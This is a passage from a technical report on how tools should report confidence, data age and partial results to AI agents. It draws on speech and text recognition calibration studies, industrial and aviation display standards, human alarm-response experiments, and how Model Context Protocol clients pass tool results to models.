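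The accuracy of confidence scores also depends on the input. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, measured an error of 1.67 points in a speech recognizer's confidence scores on audiobooks like those in its training data, and 23.84 points on unfamiliar recordings. A small add-on model that re-estimated the scores lowered the error on the unfamiliar recordings only to 18.62 points when trained on audiobooks, but to 2.27 when trained on recordings of the new kind. A developer therefore has to calibrate the scores on data like the tool's real inputs.

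A simpler correction, temperature scaling, divides the recognizer's internal scores xᵢ by a constant T before converting them to probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ/T).

If "37" has an internal score of 4 and "31" has 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of "37" from 0.98 to 0.88, but "37" remains the preferred reading. In *Improving Automatic Text Recognition with Language Models in the PyLaia Open-Source Library*, Tarride, Schneider and colleagues (2024) added this method to a handwriting recognizer because most of the recognizer's scores fell between 0.97 and 0.99.

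### Word scores in speech transcripts

A language model that uses context to correct a transcript may also change words that were right. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, tested whether showing the model each word's confidence score would prevent this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 130,000 transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease, either with the score beside each word, as in "RAFELLES[0.61]", or without scores. They also tried filters, which sent a transcript for correction only if a word's score or the sentence's score was below a threshold. The table gives the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words.

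| Speech | No correction | Correct everything, no scores | Filter by word score | Filter by sentence score | Scores in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly phrases that many speakers read | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 8.08% | 4.95% |
| Individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.94% | 9.48% |
| A different dataset, with other speech disorders | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

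On the different dataset, correcting everything nearly doubled the error rate. Showing the scores or using a filter prevented this, but neither was much better than leaving the transcripts alone. The scores helped most with spontaneous speech. On the shared phrases, which resembled much of the training data, showing the scores gave slightly worse results than omitting them. The sentence filter did much worse on those phrases, with an error rate of 8.08% against 4.95% with the scores. The other differences between the filters and the scores are small, and the researchers reported results only for each filter's best threshold.

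The trained model tried to edit 53.3% of low-scoring spontaneous sentences and 18.5% of high-scoring ones. The scores may not have caused this difference. Low-scoring sentences also contain more errors, so a model without the scores might edit them more often too. A stricter test would keep the words fixed and change only the scores.

In *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (2024), Naderi, Hermann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 transcripts from the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. They included a list of words with low confidence scores and told GPT-3.5 to change only those. The error rate fell from 8.51% to 7.55% at best, compared with 6.65% when GPT-3.5 could change anything. The restriction may explain the worse result, since it prevented GPT-3.5 from correcting errors in words with high scores.

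*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) examined nine speech recognizers and found that their confidence scores were a poor guide to errors. The best threshold for flagging errors averaged 0.55 for one recognizer and 0.94 for another. Even at the best thresholds, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36% to 64% of the errors. The researchers used the correct transcripts to choose each threshold, so a working tool would do worse. Marking suspect words also made little difference to the study's 36 editors, who reduced the error rate by 47% without marks, 48% with a moderate number and 45% with many.

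Even with filtering, a language model can make transcripts worse. Naderi and colleagues used the largest Whisper model and sent GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the transcripts of only about half of the clearer recordings, but the error rate rose from 2.78% to between 2.83% and 3.21%. When the recognizer is already good, a language model without access to the audio may not improve the transcript much.

### Alternative readings

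A recognizer can also return several candidate readings. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a language model received the five best transcripts of each West Frisian sentence. It either chose one or wrote its own version, which could contain words found in none of the five. Naderi and colleagues review earlier work in which such lists had mixed results. In one study, the lists alone did not improve results, but they helped once the model had seen worked examples or been trained.

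A plain list doesn't show how likely it is to include the right answer. In *Proof-of-Perception*, Fayyazi and Akrami (2026) use conformal sets, which grow or shrink so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. A clear digit might produce the set {37}, and a smudged one {31, 37}. Their system runs more tools only when the sets leave too much doubt, and it outperformed several standard agent designs on questions about documents and charts. As with other calibration methods, the guarantee depends on test data that resemble the tool's real inputs.

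### Scores from scanned text and video

Hemmer and colleagues added each region's confidence score directly to the numbers that represent its text inside BERT, a small language model from 2018, instead of putting the score in a prompt. They then trained the model to find recognition errors. Some of their results follow, given as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Documents and recognizer | Threshold on the score alone | Text alone | Text and score |
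|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts, Google | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Receipts, Amazon | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Receipts, EasyOCR | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Private business documents, Google | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Adding the score usually helped the model, but applying a threshold to the score without using a language model sometimes worked better. Training let BERT learn what a given recognizer's scores meant, but an agent that reads "0.93" in a prompt must already know what that number means or be told.

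*Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (He, Choi and Yoon, 2026) describes a system that puts confidence scores from several tools into the prompt of a model that answers questions about video. The tools read text, detect objects and track movement. The system multiplies each tool's confidence by a measure of how clear its input frames were, based on the worst third of them. The model then sorts the results into high, medium and low tiers. It bases its answer on high-tier results, counts medium-tier results only if they agree, and uses low-tier results only when it has nothing better.

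Adding the scores raised accuracy from 49.4% to 52.6% with no further training. A tool can be confident about a blurred number plate, so its confidence alone isn't enough to judge a result. In a trained version, removing the input-quality measure lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 43.1%, but the scores were also part of the training reward, so the drop may not be due only to the model no longer seeing that measure. He and colleagues didn't report a separate result for text recognition.

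### Scores beside retrieved passages

Experiments with retrieved passages have mostly used scores computed after the search, not the search engine's own. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rated each passage by how closely it resembled the others and put the rating in the prompt. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 43.0% to 50.0% for Mistral 7B but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% for Gemma 7B. The method also ran each question several times with different ratings and kept the most typical answer, so the ratings may not explain all of the gain. Passages that repeat the same mistake would also get high ratings, because they resemble one another.

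*CalVerT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) showed agents two kinds of score at each step, one for the model's confidence in its draft answer and one for how well the retrieved passages supported it. The prompt explained both but set no threshold. The table gives F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, for agents without special training.

| Question set | Qwen3-32B, no scores | Qwen3-32B, scores | Mistral 24B, no scores | Mistral 24B, scores |
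|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 71.1 | 72.5 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.0 | 69.7 | 68.0 | 70.8 |
| MuSiQue | 42.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 | 34.7 |
| WiTQA | 82.2 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 89.2 |

Of these differences, only Qwen's gains on 2WikiMultihopQA and WiTQA and Mistral's loss on HotpotQA are clearly larger than chance would explain. On the first three sets, the agents mostly took fewer steps, but producing the scores took so much computation that the total rose by 159% to 247% in the four cases measured.

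Giving the agent an incomplete set of scores made its answers much worse. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen's F1 fell to 39.2 when it received only the confidence score, which the system had computed before any retrieval. The agent kept revising its answer and splitting the question until it ran out of steps, because no score could show that the new passages had answered the question.

### Number, mark, alternatives or filter

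These studies used different models and tasks, so they can't establish a general ranking, but each method has a characteristic weakness.

| Method | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Best on spontaneous speech for a model trained with scores, mixed for untrained agents | The model has to know the scale |
| Mark doubtful words | Worse than free correction for GPT-3.5 | Errors with high scores get no mark |
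| Supply alternatives | Mixed for speech, promising for documents | The right reading may not be on the list |
| Filter by threshold | Close to showing the number, except for the sentence filter on one of three speech sets | A threshold for one recognizer may not suit another |

A filter has one practical advantage. The developer can set its threshold on past data, and the model never has to interpret the score.

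### Why a model may ignore the number

Search agents barely changed their behavior when a tool labelled its passages low-confidence. That warning was in words, so although models may also misunderstand a score's scale, that can't be the whole explanation. In *CalVerT*, where the prompt explained the scores, the average confidence score was 0.98 when Qwen3-32B accepted an answer and 0.59 when it searched again. The smaller Qwen3-8B did worse with the scores than without them until Vinod and colleagues trained it to use them, so explaining scores seems to help only models that can act on the explanation.

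Poor calibration is a less likely reason, because a model can't detect it from a single score. The evidence suggests that models follow bad scores instead of ignoring them. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their method to Whisper transcripts from a different dataset, the error rate was 8.51% with one setting of the score formula and 15.40% with another. Without correction, it was 8.64%. The setting that gave 15.40% gave the best result on the shared phrases.

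Fluent text may also outweigh the confidence score. Without scores, Llama changed the correct "teased" to the more common "asked". The version trained with scores kept "teased", which had a score of 0.99, but changed "trained" to the correct "trading" despite a score of 0.96. It apparently weighed the score against the context. Context helps less with stock figures, because 31 and 37 are equally plausible. The idea that fluent text outweighs the score also fits the search agents, which had readable passages. Researchers could test it directly by attaching the same low score to a garbled reading and to a plausible one.

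### When a tool should return a score

A tool should show the model a score only if the tool's developer has calibrated that score on similar inputs and the agent can act on a low one, such as by rescanning the page or asking a person. Otherwise, code should apply a threshold or the tool should leave the score out. Raw search scores should stay inside the tool, where code can use them to rank and discard passages.

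The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong reading costs L and a check costs C, checking is worthwhile when the probability p of a correct reading is below

1 − C/L.

If a wrong stock figure costs the shop £40 and a check costs £2, the threshold for accepting a reading without a check is 0.95. With the badly calibrated recognizer above, the agent would accept readings scored 0.95, although only 90% of them were right. Errors would then cost the shop an average of £4 per accepted reading, twice the cost of a check.

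For a smudged delivery note, the tool could return this:

```json
{
  "readings": [
    {"units": 37, "probability": 0.74},
    {"units": 31, "probability": 0.23}
  ],
  "probability_means": "chance that this matches the printed number",
  "calibrated_on": "1,200 Perth delivery notes, October 2026",
  "average_calibration_error": 0.02,
  "check_below": 0.95
}
```

If the tool returned only "37, confidence 0.74", the agent would have to check before accepting any order. With both readings and their probabilities, it can accept an order for 30 without checking, because both readings allow it and their combined probability is 0.97. An order for 35 still needs a check. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related point that a single score may show that an answer is risky without showing which repair to choose.

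The calibration note shows where the score applies. If Perth changes its scanner or starts sending handwritten notes, the developer has to measure the error again. Until then, the tool should return the readings without probabilities and flag them for checking.

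## How human operators respond to stale-data and data-quality indicators

Like agents, factory operators and pilots act on readings they can't check themselves. Designers of their displays dealt with old and doubtful data long before language models called tools. Standards and accidents in these fields help show what an indicator should report. Experiments also show how people respond to indicators, although some responses depend on human attention and memory.

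### Quality codes on industrial readings

OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial devices and control software. Under OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, a reading can carry a status code and two timestamps. The status is good, uncertain or bad, and a program must check it before using the value. If the status is bad, the server must send an empty value, so an operator's screen has no plausible number to show beside the warning. By contrast, search agents that received a low-confidence warning still had the passages to use.

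The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* lists more specific codes that give the reason for the status. Several would suit the stock tool.

| Status | Reason | Similar result for the kettles |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Contact with the source has failed, and this is the last good value | Perth stopped answering, so the tool repeats Perth's 06:10 figure |
| Uncertain | Fewer sources are good than the calculation requires | The total for Scotland covers Glasgow only |
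| Uncertain | A person overwrote the value | A clerk typed in the figure |
| Bad | There is no contact with the source and no earlier value | Perth has not answered since the service started |

A "good" status can mean that nothing checked the value, because a server that doesn't support status information must mark every reading "good". There is also a "good" code for a value that someone entered by hand after disconnecting the input.

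The source timestamp should give the time of the last change, and other servers must pass it on unaltered. The server timestamp gives the time when a server received the value or could last confirm it was accurate. Suppose a device checks a value every half second but sends only changes, and the last change was three minutes ago. The source timestamp is three minutes old, while the server timestamp is at most half a second old. Together they show that the value is steady and the connection works, which a single "last changed" time can't show.

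However, the server timestamp changes meaning when contact fails. It then shows when the server last checked the connection, and the time the value was last verified is no longer available. A program that used only the timestamp could treat a recent failed check as a recent reading, so it has to read the status first. OPC UA also has no general code for stale data, so the receiving program has to estimate a reading's age from the timestamps.

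Operator displays put some of these codes beside the number. *Process Bar Graphs and Values*, part of a manual for an ABB control system, describes a panel that prints a question mark in front of a value with bad data quality and uses the same position for letters such as H (high) and L (low). A display can also leave a failed reading blank, but that hides the last known value, which may still be useful. OPC UA supports both approaches, emptying bad values and keeping the last good one with an uncertain status.

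The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also treats failed instruments as a display problem. It reviews control rooms against its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which cover data quality, update rates and displays with degraded instruments. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) presents the research behind the guidance on degraded instruments, drawing on experiments, plant experience and past failures.

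### The age of a radar image

Cockpit displays can show pilots weather-radar images that a service provider assembles from several ground stations, along with each image's age. In a safety alert, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) warned that the display measures this age from when the provider creates the image, not from when the radars detect the weather. A new image may also contain no new data from some stations. The weather data are therefore always older than the displayed age, in extreme cases by 15 to 20 minutes, during which a storm moving at 30 miles an hour can travel up to 10 miles.

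In one of the two fatal accidents the alert describes, a helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee, in March 2010. About halfway through the flight, its display had received a weather image marked as about one minute old, but the weather data were about five minutes old. The image showed severe weather about seven miles from the base where the pilot was trying to land, when the weather was just reaching the base.

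In December 2011 a Piper aeroplane broke up in flight near Bryan, Texas, after entering a developing rain shower. The last three weather images would probably have shown an age of one minute, but their data were about six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The aircraft would probably still have appeared clear of the rain on the display. The pilot and four passengers died, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. In its alert, the NTSB did not attribute either crash to the age label, so the cases show how far the label could mislead but don't establish that a better label would have prevented the crashes.

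The label correctly gave the age of the image, but pilots needed the age of the weather data. A timestamp's name should therefore identify the event it dates. For a stock total built from figures of different ages, the names "total_computed_at" and "oldest_stock_figure_as_of" would distinguish the two times.

The NTSB told pilots to remember that the display shows where the weather was, not where it is. Its staff had found general discussion of delays in pilots' guides, but nothing on how far the displayed age could differ from the true age. Training can partly make up for a misleading label only if the trainers know how large the error is.

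### The valve light at Three Mile Island

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened as intended but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean the valve was closed and did not heed other signs that it was open.

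The light was one of several causes. The operators also cut back the emergency water supply. The commission concluded that if they had not, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

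A tool makes the same substitution if it returns "reserved: true" as soon as it has sent a reservation request. At that point, "request_sent: true" would be accurate. The tool should return "reservation_found: true" only after it has looked up the reservation. The difference matters most for writes that can fail after the service has accepted them.

### Quality tags and decisions

In *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process*, Price and Shanks (2011) tested whether people change their choices when a display marks some data as inaccurate. They asked 62 postgraduates to choose an apartment from a database of 100. About half saw a traffic light showing how accurate each attribute was, such as rent or commuting time, and the light for commuting time was red. The researchers designed the data so that one apartment was clearly best without this warning and less attractive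 with it.

Each student used one of two search programs. One added up scores across all the chosen attributes, and the other sorted the apartments by the most important attribute first.

| Measure | Added scores, no tags | Added scores, tags | Sorted by attribute, no tags | Sorted by attribute, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the most popular apartment | 12 of 15 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 14 | 6 of 17 |
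| Average decision time, relative to no tags | – | 54% longer | – | 22% longer |

Only the 54% increase in time was statistically significant. The fall from 12 of 15 to 8 of 16 might be real, but the groups were too small to confirm it. The students' explanations, though, suggest that the tags had little influence. Of the 33 who saw them, only two ignored commuting time because of its poor quality. Nearly all the others understood the warning but considered commuting time too important to leave out. Some planned to check it when they visited, and one remarked that no other information was available.

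These students had a warning but couldn't get a better figure during the task. An agent in that position may also use a doubtful value, which is a reason to put a next step beside the warning. The experiment compared tags with no tags, but never a red light with a green one on the same attribute, so it can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the time needed to read any tags.

Earlier results were mixed. Shanks (2001) found in *The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes* that accuracy tags changed decisions when people eliminated options one attribute at a time, but not when they added up scores. Price and Shanks suspected that people in earlier experiments had interpreted the tags differently, because the only explanation they received was a label such as "reliability". In preparatory interviews, one decision maker said she would not trust quality information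 unless she knew how it was derived.

### Compliance, reliance and false alarms

A warning system affects people even when it shows no warning. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means assuming that all is well when there is none. In principle, compliance should depend on how often warnings are right, and reliance on how often all is in fact well when no warning appears.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people treat the two separately. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and the others heard alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each imperfect aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials, and the students knew which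 kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Average response time to a failure | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

The detection score, d′, measures how well people distinguish failures from normal readings, and higher is better. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse on both measures than students with no aid. The differences between students with the miss-prone aid and students with no aid could have been due to chance.

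False alarms reduced compliance. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm if their aid often gave false ones, compared with 0.37 seconds if it never did. Those who often got false alarms seem to have checked the gauge first, although they still accepted 35% of the false alarms.

More surprisingly, false alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and no more than 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids could be due to chance, but tracking was clearly worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the perfect one. Dixon and colleagues suggest that conspicuous false alarms may make people distrust the whole system. The students may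 also have watched the gauge because they expected an alarm, which sounded in 72 of 80 trials.

Real faults are usually much rarer than one in two, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose one stock result in 100 comes from an old copy, and a check catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of current results. In 10,000 results, it would flag 90 old ones and 495 current ones, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right. Designers often accept false alarms and set thresholds low to avoid missing a dangerous event. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which repeated false alarms lower trust, slow responses and make people less likely to respond at all.

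The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability. The paper also cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same when false-alarm rates varied.

### When the display states that all is well

A marker such as "checks: all passed" distinguishes a completed check from a missing one, but it could also make the reader less careful. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested a similar message on 152 people without medical training. Each person searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained cancer. A simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 clear ones.

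In two experiments, a message appeared only when the aid suspected cancer. In the other two, the aid also marked unflagged images "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The participants knew what messages to expect, so no message meant the same as an explicit all-clear. Each was wrong for 10 of 190 images.

People missed more cancers when every image had a message. The gap in misses between unflagged and flagged cancers was also wider, which Patterson and Kunar interpret as greater over-reliance on the aid. The number of false alarms did not differ. People missed the fewest cancers when the message "Cancer Present" appeared on suspicious images only. None of the experiments included a group without the aid. In one experiment, people missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, and this result is unexplained.

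This is a reason to be cautious about all-clear markers, but not to remove them from tool results. The simulated aid always ran, so its silence could only mean that it had found no problem. When a tool returns no marker, the check may not have run at all. A narrow marker, such as "both warehouses replied", shows that the check ran but doesn't imply that the figure is current.

### What applies to language models

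Some of these findings are about the information on the display, so they apply to any reader. Others depend on how people divide their attention or learn from experience.

| Finding | Why it occurs | Does it apply to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| A recent image can contain old weather data | The label dates the wrong event | Yes |
| A valve light can suggest that an open valve is closed | The light reports a command, not its result | Yes |
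| "Good" can mean unchecked | One code covers two conditions | Yes |
| Watching the gauge worsens joystick tracking | People divide their attention between tasks | Not directly, though extra text can affect a model's accuracy |
| False alarms slow later responses | People learn to doubt the warnings | Possibly, if the model can see earlier alarms |
| An explicit all-clear increases misses | People probably search less carefully | Unknown |

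In the first three rows, even a more capable reader can't recover the missing fact from the indicator alone. The operators at Three Mile Island had other evidence, and an agent may too, but the designer can't count on them to use it. Pilots can learn to add several minutes to a displayed age. A model would need that correction in its training or prompt, and it is simpler to correct the age field itself.

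The way data age is presented probably matters differently for people and models. A busy pilot can read "8 minutes old" without subtracting one clock time from another. Stating the elapsed time in words made little difference for the models in *TicToc*.

The finding that false alarms erode operators' trust is the hardest to apply to models. Unlike a person, a model normally starts a new task with no memory of earlier false alarms, unless the harness stores a record or a developer trains the model on past runs. A model also doesn't tire over a long shift. But earlier warnings stay in the context window during a long task, and the model may learn from them that refetching is usually pointless. Even if it doesn't, every false warning causes a needless call, and the people who run the agent may switch the warnings off.

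A simple experiment could test whether false alarms erode an agent's compliance and reliance within one task. The agent would receive ten warnings that a stock figure may be old and refetch it each time. The new figures would show that the warnings were right in half the runs and false in the other half. The agent would then receive "units: 37" for the kettle order, with the same warning in some runs and none in others. If agents refetched the warned figure less often after false alarms than after correct warnings, that would indicate reduced compliance. If they refetched the unwarned figure more often, that would indicate reduced reliance, the spillover that Dixon and colleagues found in people.

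## What agent tool protocols can carry

A designer who wants to add an as-of time or a "partial" status to the stock tool has to fit it into a message format that the agent's software understands. Many agents use the format defined by the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, an AI application such as Claude Code uses a client, which is part of its harness, to connect to servers that provide tools.

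### One call and its result

The client asks the server for a list of its tools and gives the model their descriptions. When the model picks one, the client sends a request. This is the kettle lookup in the revision of 28 July 2026, without the version details that every request must also include:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "stock_lookup",
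    "arguments": {"region": "Scotland", "product": "KT-40"}
  }
}
```

The server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "units: 37"}],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The value "complete" means only that the server has finished answering, while "input_required" means that the server needs more information first. A total calculated from only the first of two pages would still be marked "complete", and so would an error.

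The shared id lets the client match the reply to its request, but it can't identify a reservation across retries. The July revision removed a feature that let servers resend lost replies. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, clients should now send the request again under a new id if the connection breaks, which could reserve the kettles twice. The stable operation identifier therefore has to be one of the tool's arguments.

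### Where each kind of metadata fits

MCP has two ways to report a failure. A protocol error replaces the result and covers unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors. A tool execution error is a result with "isError: true", and covers invalid arguments and failed calls to other services. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients show tool execution errors to the model, but lets them withhold protocol errors. So if the stock service crashes, the MCP server in front of it should catch the failure and return a result with the flag set. The flag has only two values, so the tool still needs its own status field.

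That field can go in "structuredContent", which holds data for programs to read. The tool can declare an "outputSchema" that describes this data. If the schema requires "status" and "as_of", the server must supply both, and the client should check that it did.

Not every client checks results against the server's schema. In August 2026, cchadha2 tested a server built to break its own schema, for example by sending a price in words instead of a number (*mcp-response-types-lab*). The official client library rejected the result, but Claude Desktop, claude.ai and Claude Code let it through without an error, so a server should validate its own output.

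Each block of content can also carry three annotations. "Audience" marks the block as meant for the user, the model or both. "Priority" runs from 0 for optional to 1 for effectively required, so it measures importance, not confidence. "LastModified" is less clear because the Model Context Protocol draft schema of May 2026 defines it as the time of the last change, but gives the time a resource was attached as one example. A file written in March and attached today could therefore carry either date.

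A tool can return a link to a resource, which is data that the server offers at a separate address where the client can read it. Developers can put anything without a standard place in "_meta", an open object whose field names they choose. Servers should now identify themselves there in every result, which shows which software produced the result but not where its data came from.

| Fact about the kettle result | Standard field in a tool result | Elsewhere in MCP |
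|---|---|---|
| The call failed | isError | Protocol error |
| Perth is missing | None | None |
| More shelves exist | None | A cursor on lists of tools, prompts and resources |
| When the data last changed | lastModified, on a content block | The same, on resources |
| As-of time | None | None |
| How long to reuse the figure | None | ttlMs, on lists and resource reads |
| Where the data came from | Address of a linked or embedded resource | The same, on resources |
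| Coverage or confidence | None | None |

In *mcp_types*, the type definitions from the Model Context Protocol's official Python library, suggestions for completing a half-typed argument can carry "total" and "has_more" fields. Tool results are more important, but oddly they have neither field, so each tool has to define its own.

Tool descriptions can include "openWorldHint", which OpenAI's *Reference* explains as a declaration that the tool accesses the public internet or other open-ended sources. This is unrelated to the open-world assumption about missing records, though readers of database theory may confuse the two.

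### Expiry times for lists and resources

MCP's freshness field began as a way to avoid fetching lists of tools too often. Clients could not tell a list that changed once a day from one that changed every second. *TTL for List Results* (SEP-2549; McCaffrey, 2026) proposed two fields. The first, `ttlMs`, gives the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat a result as fresh. The second, `cacheScope`, is "public" if a shared cache may give the result to any user and "private" if it may not.

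Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires both fields on six kinds of completed result: the server's description of itself, lists of tools, prompts, resources and resource templates, and the contents of a resource. The changelog lists all of these except the server's description. Neither document includes the results of tool calls. Likewise, the Python library's class for tool results doesn't inherit the caching fields, and the C# library's *Interface ICacheableResult* lists the same six operations. The expiry time therefore applies to the stock tool's description, not to the stock figure.

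McCaffrey doesn't explain why the proposal leaves out tool calls, but including them would carry an obvious risk. A client that reused a stored reply to a reservation request would report a reservation without making one.

A result counts as fresh while

current time < time received + ttlMs.

If the server sends a notice that the data have changed, the result becomes stale at once. Otherwise it stays fresh until its time limit runs out, and the client fetches the data again when it next needs them.

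The formula counts the lifetime from when the client received the result, and MCP has no counterpart to HTTP's Age header. Suppose a shared gateway stores a public stock file at 14:00 with a ten-minute lifetime. A client that gets the file from the gateway at 14:09 would treat it as fresh until 14:19, unless the gateway shortened the lifetime before passing it on.

MCP also lets a client use a stale result if fetching a new one fails. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python client returns the error instead, and it never keeps a result for more than 24 hours, whatever the server allows.

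A designer could give the stock figure an expiry time by having the tool return a link to a resource, because reading the resource returns a lifetime (`ttlMs`). But agents often leave saved files unopened and may do the same with the link. Even if they open it, the lifetime won't show how old the figure is.

### What clients pass to the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets the message format but, according to its documentation, leaves applications to manage the model's context. A client can therefore receive a field intact and never pass it to the model.

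*Structured Content vs Content* (2026) is a survey based on the source code of 19 open-source clients in June 2026. It counts Microsoft's agent framework twice, because the Python and .NET versions behave differently. For a result with both text and structured content, the clients did the following:

| What the model receives | Clients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10 | Gemini CLI, Cline, Zed |
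| Structured content only | 4 | Codex, VS Code |
| Both | 5 | Google's ADK for Python, opencode |

If the stock tool put "units: 37" in the text and the as-of time only in the structured content, the model would get only the number in ten of the clients and only the time in four others. One of the text-only clients, crewAI, passes on just the first block of text, so it would drop a warning in a second block.

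Tests of commercial clients found similar differences. Beno (2026), in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, built a server that put one random code in the text and another in the structured content, then asked the model to repeat every code it could see. Repeating a code shows that the model received it, while failing to repeat one is weaker evidence that it didn't. The test by cchadha2 instead put a different price in each field.

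| Client | Text and structured content | Structured content only |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Text | Nothing |
| Claude Code | Structured content | Structured content |
| ChatGPT desktop (Codex) | Structured content | Structured content |
| claude.ai | Text | Structured content |
| Claude Desktop | The tests disagree | Structured content |

Beno found that Claude Desktop passed the structured content to the model, while cchadha2 found that it passed the text. The tests were ten days apart, so a different version or type of connection could explain the conflicting results.

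In Cursor, the model received an empty result and no error, but the chat window displayed the full structured content, so a user would think the model had it too. Cursor's staff confirmed the problem and advised developers to put a copy of the data in the result's text.

The reverse fault occurred with a server for GitLab, a code-hosting site. A bug report, GitLab's *MCP server*, describes a request to list open merge requests, which are proposed code changes. The server put the list in the text and only paging details in the structured content. Claude Code showed only the paging details, which included "total_size: 1006", although there were eight merge requests. The number apparently measured the length of the text, but an agent that saw nothing else could have reported 1,006 merge requests.

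The "_meta" object is a poor place for a warning because, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the model never receives it. The object exists partly for MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server display its own interface inside a chat. A preview of the extension's MCP documentation recommends "_meta" for identifiers and timestamps, but a designer who followed that advice would hide the as-of time from the agent. Clients that convert the whole result to text may pass it to the model anyway, but a tool can't depend on that.

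Some servers drop metadata before it reaches the agent. A companion survey, also called *Structured Content vs Content* (2026), examined 22 popular servers and found that only three sent structured content. Another declared schemas in its code but removed them before sending. The server for Tavily, a search service, received relevance scores from the service but kept only each result's title, address and text. Dropping raw search scores may do little harm, but the same filtering would also remove a count or a date.

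### How other interfaces compare

OpenAI's format for ChatGPT is built on MCP and uses the same three fields. According to its documentation, the model receives both the text and the structured content, while only the user interface receives "_meta". In the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, by contrast, the model doesn't see structured content when text is present, and in Beno's test, ChatGPT's desktop app preferred the structured content. A developer who reads only one of these accounts could put a warning where some models won't see it.

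Anthropic's search-result format requires a source for every result, whereas an MCP tool can return text without one. But neither the format nor MCP has a standard way to report that a stock figure omits Perth.

### Writing a result for different clients

The safest design puts the important facts in the first block of text and repeats them in the structured content. If Perth doesn't reply, the result could be:

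```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Partial result. Glasgow had 37 units at 13:59 UTC on 4 December 2026. Perth did not reply, so Scotland has at least 37."
  }],
  "structuredContent": {
    "status": "partial",
    "units_by_warehouse": {"Glasgow": 37},
    "as_of": "2026-12-04T13:59:00Z",
    "missing": ["Perth"]
  },
  "isError": false
}
```

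A model that receives either version can tell that the figure is partial and when it was true. The server should generate both versions from the same record, because otherwise different clients may act on different facts. In cchadha2's test, the text gave a price of $25 and the structured content gave $9.99. Claude.ai and Claude Code reported different prices for the same product.

Clients that pass on both versions use about twice as many tokens. The extra tokens hardly matter for one stock figure, but they do for a list of 250 rows. The server could shorten the text to a summary, but a model that receives only the text would then not get the rows.

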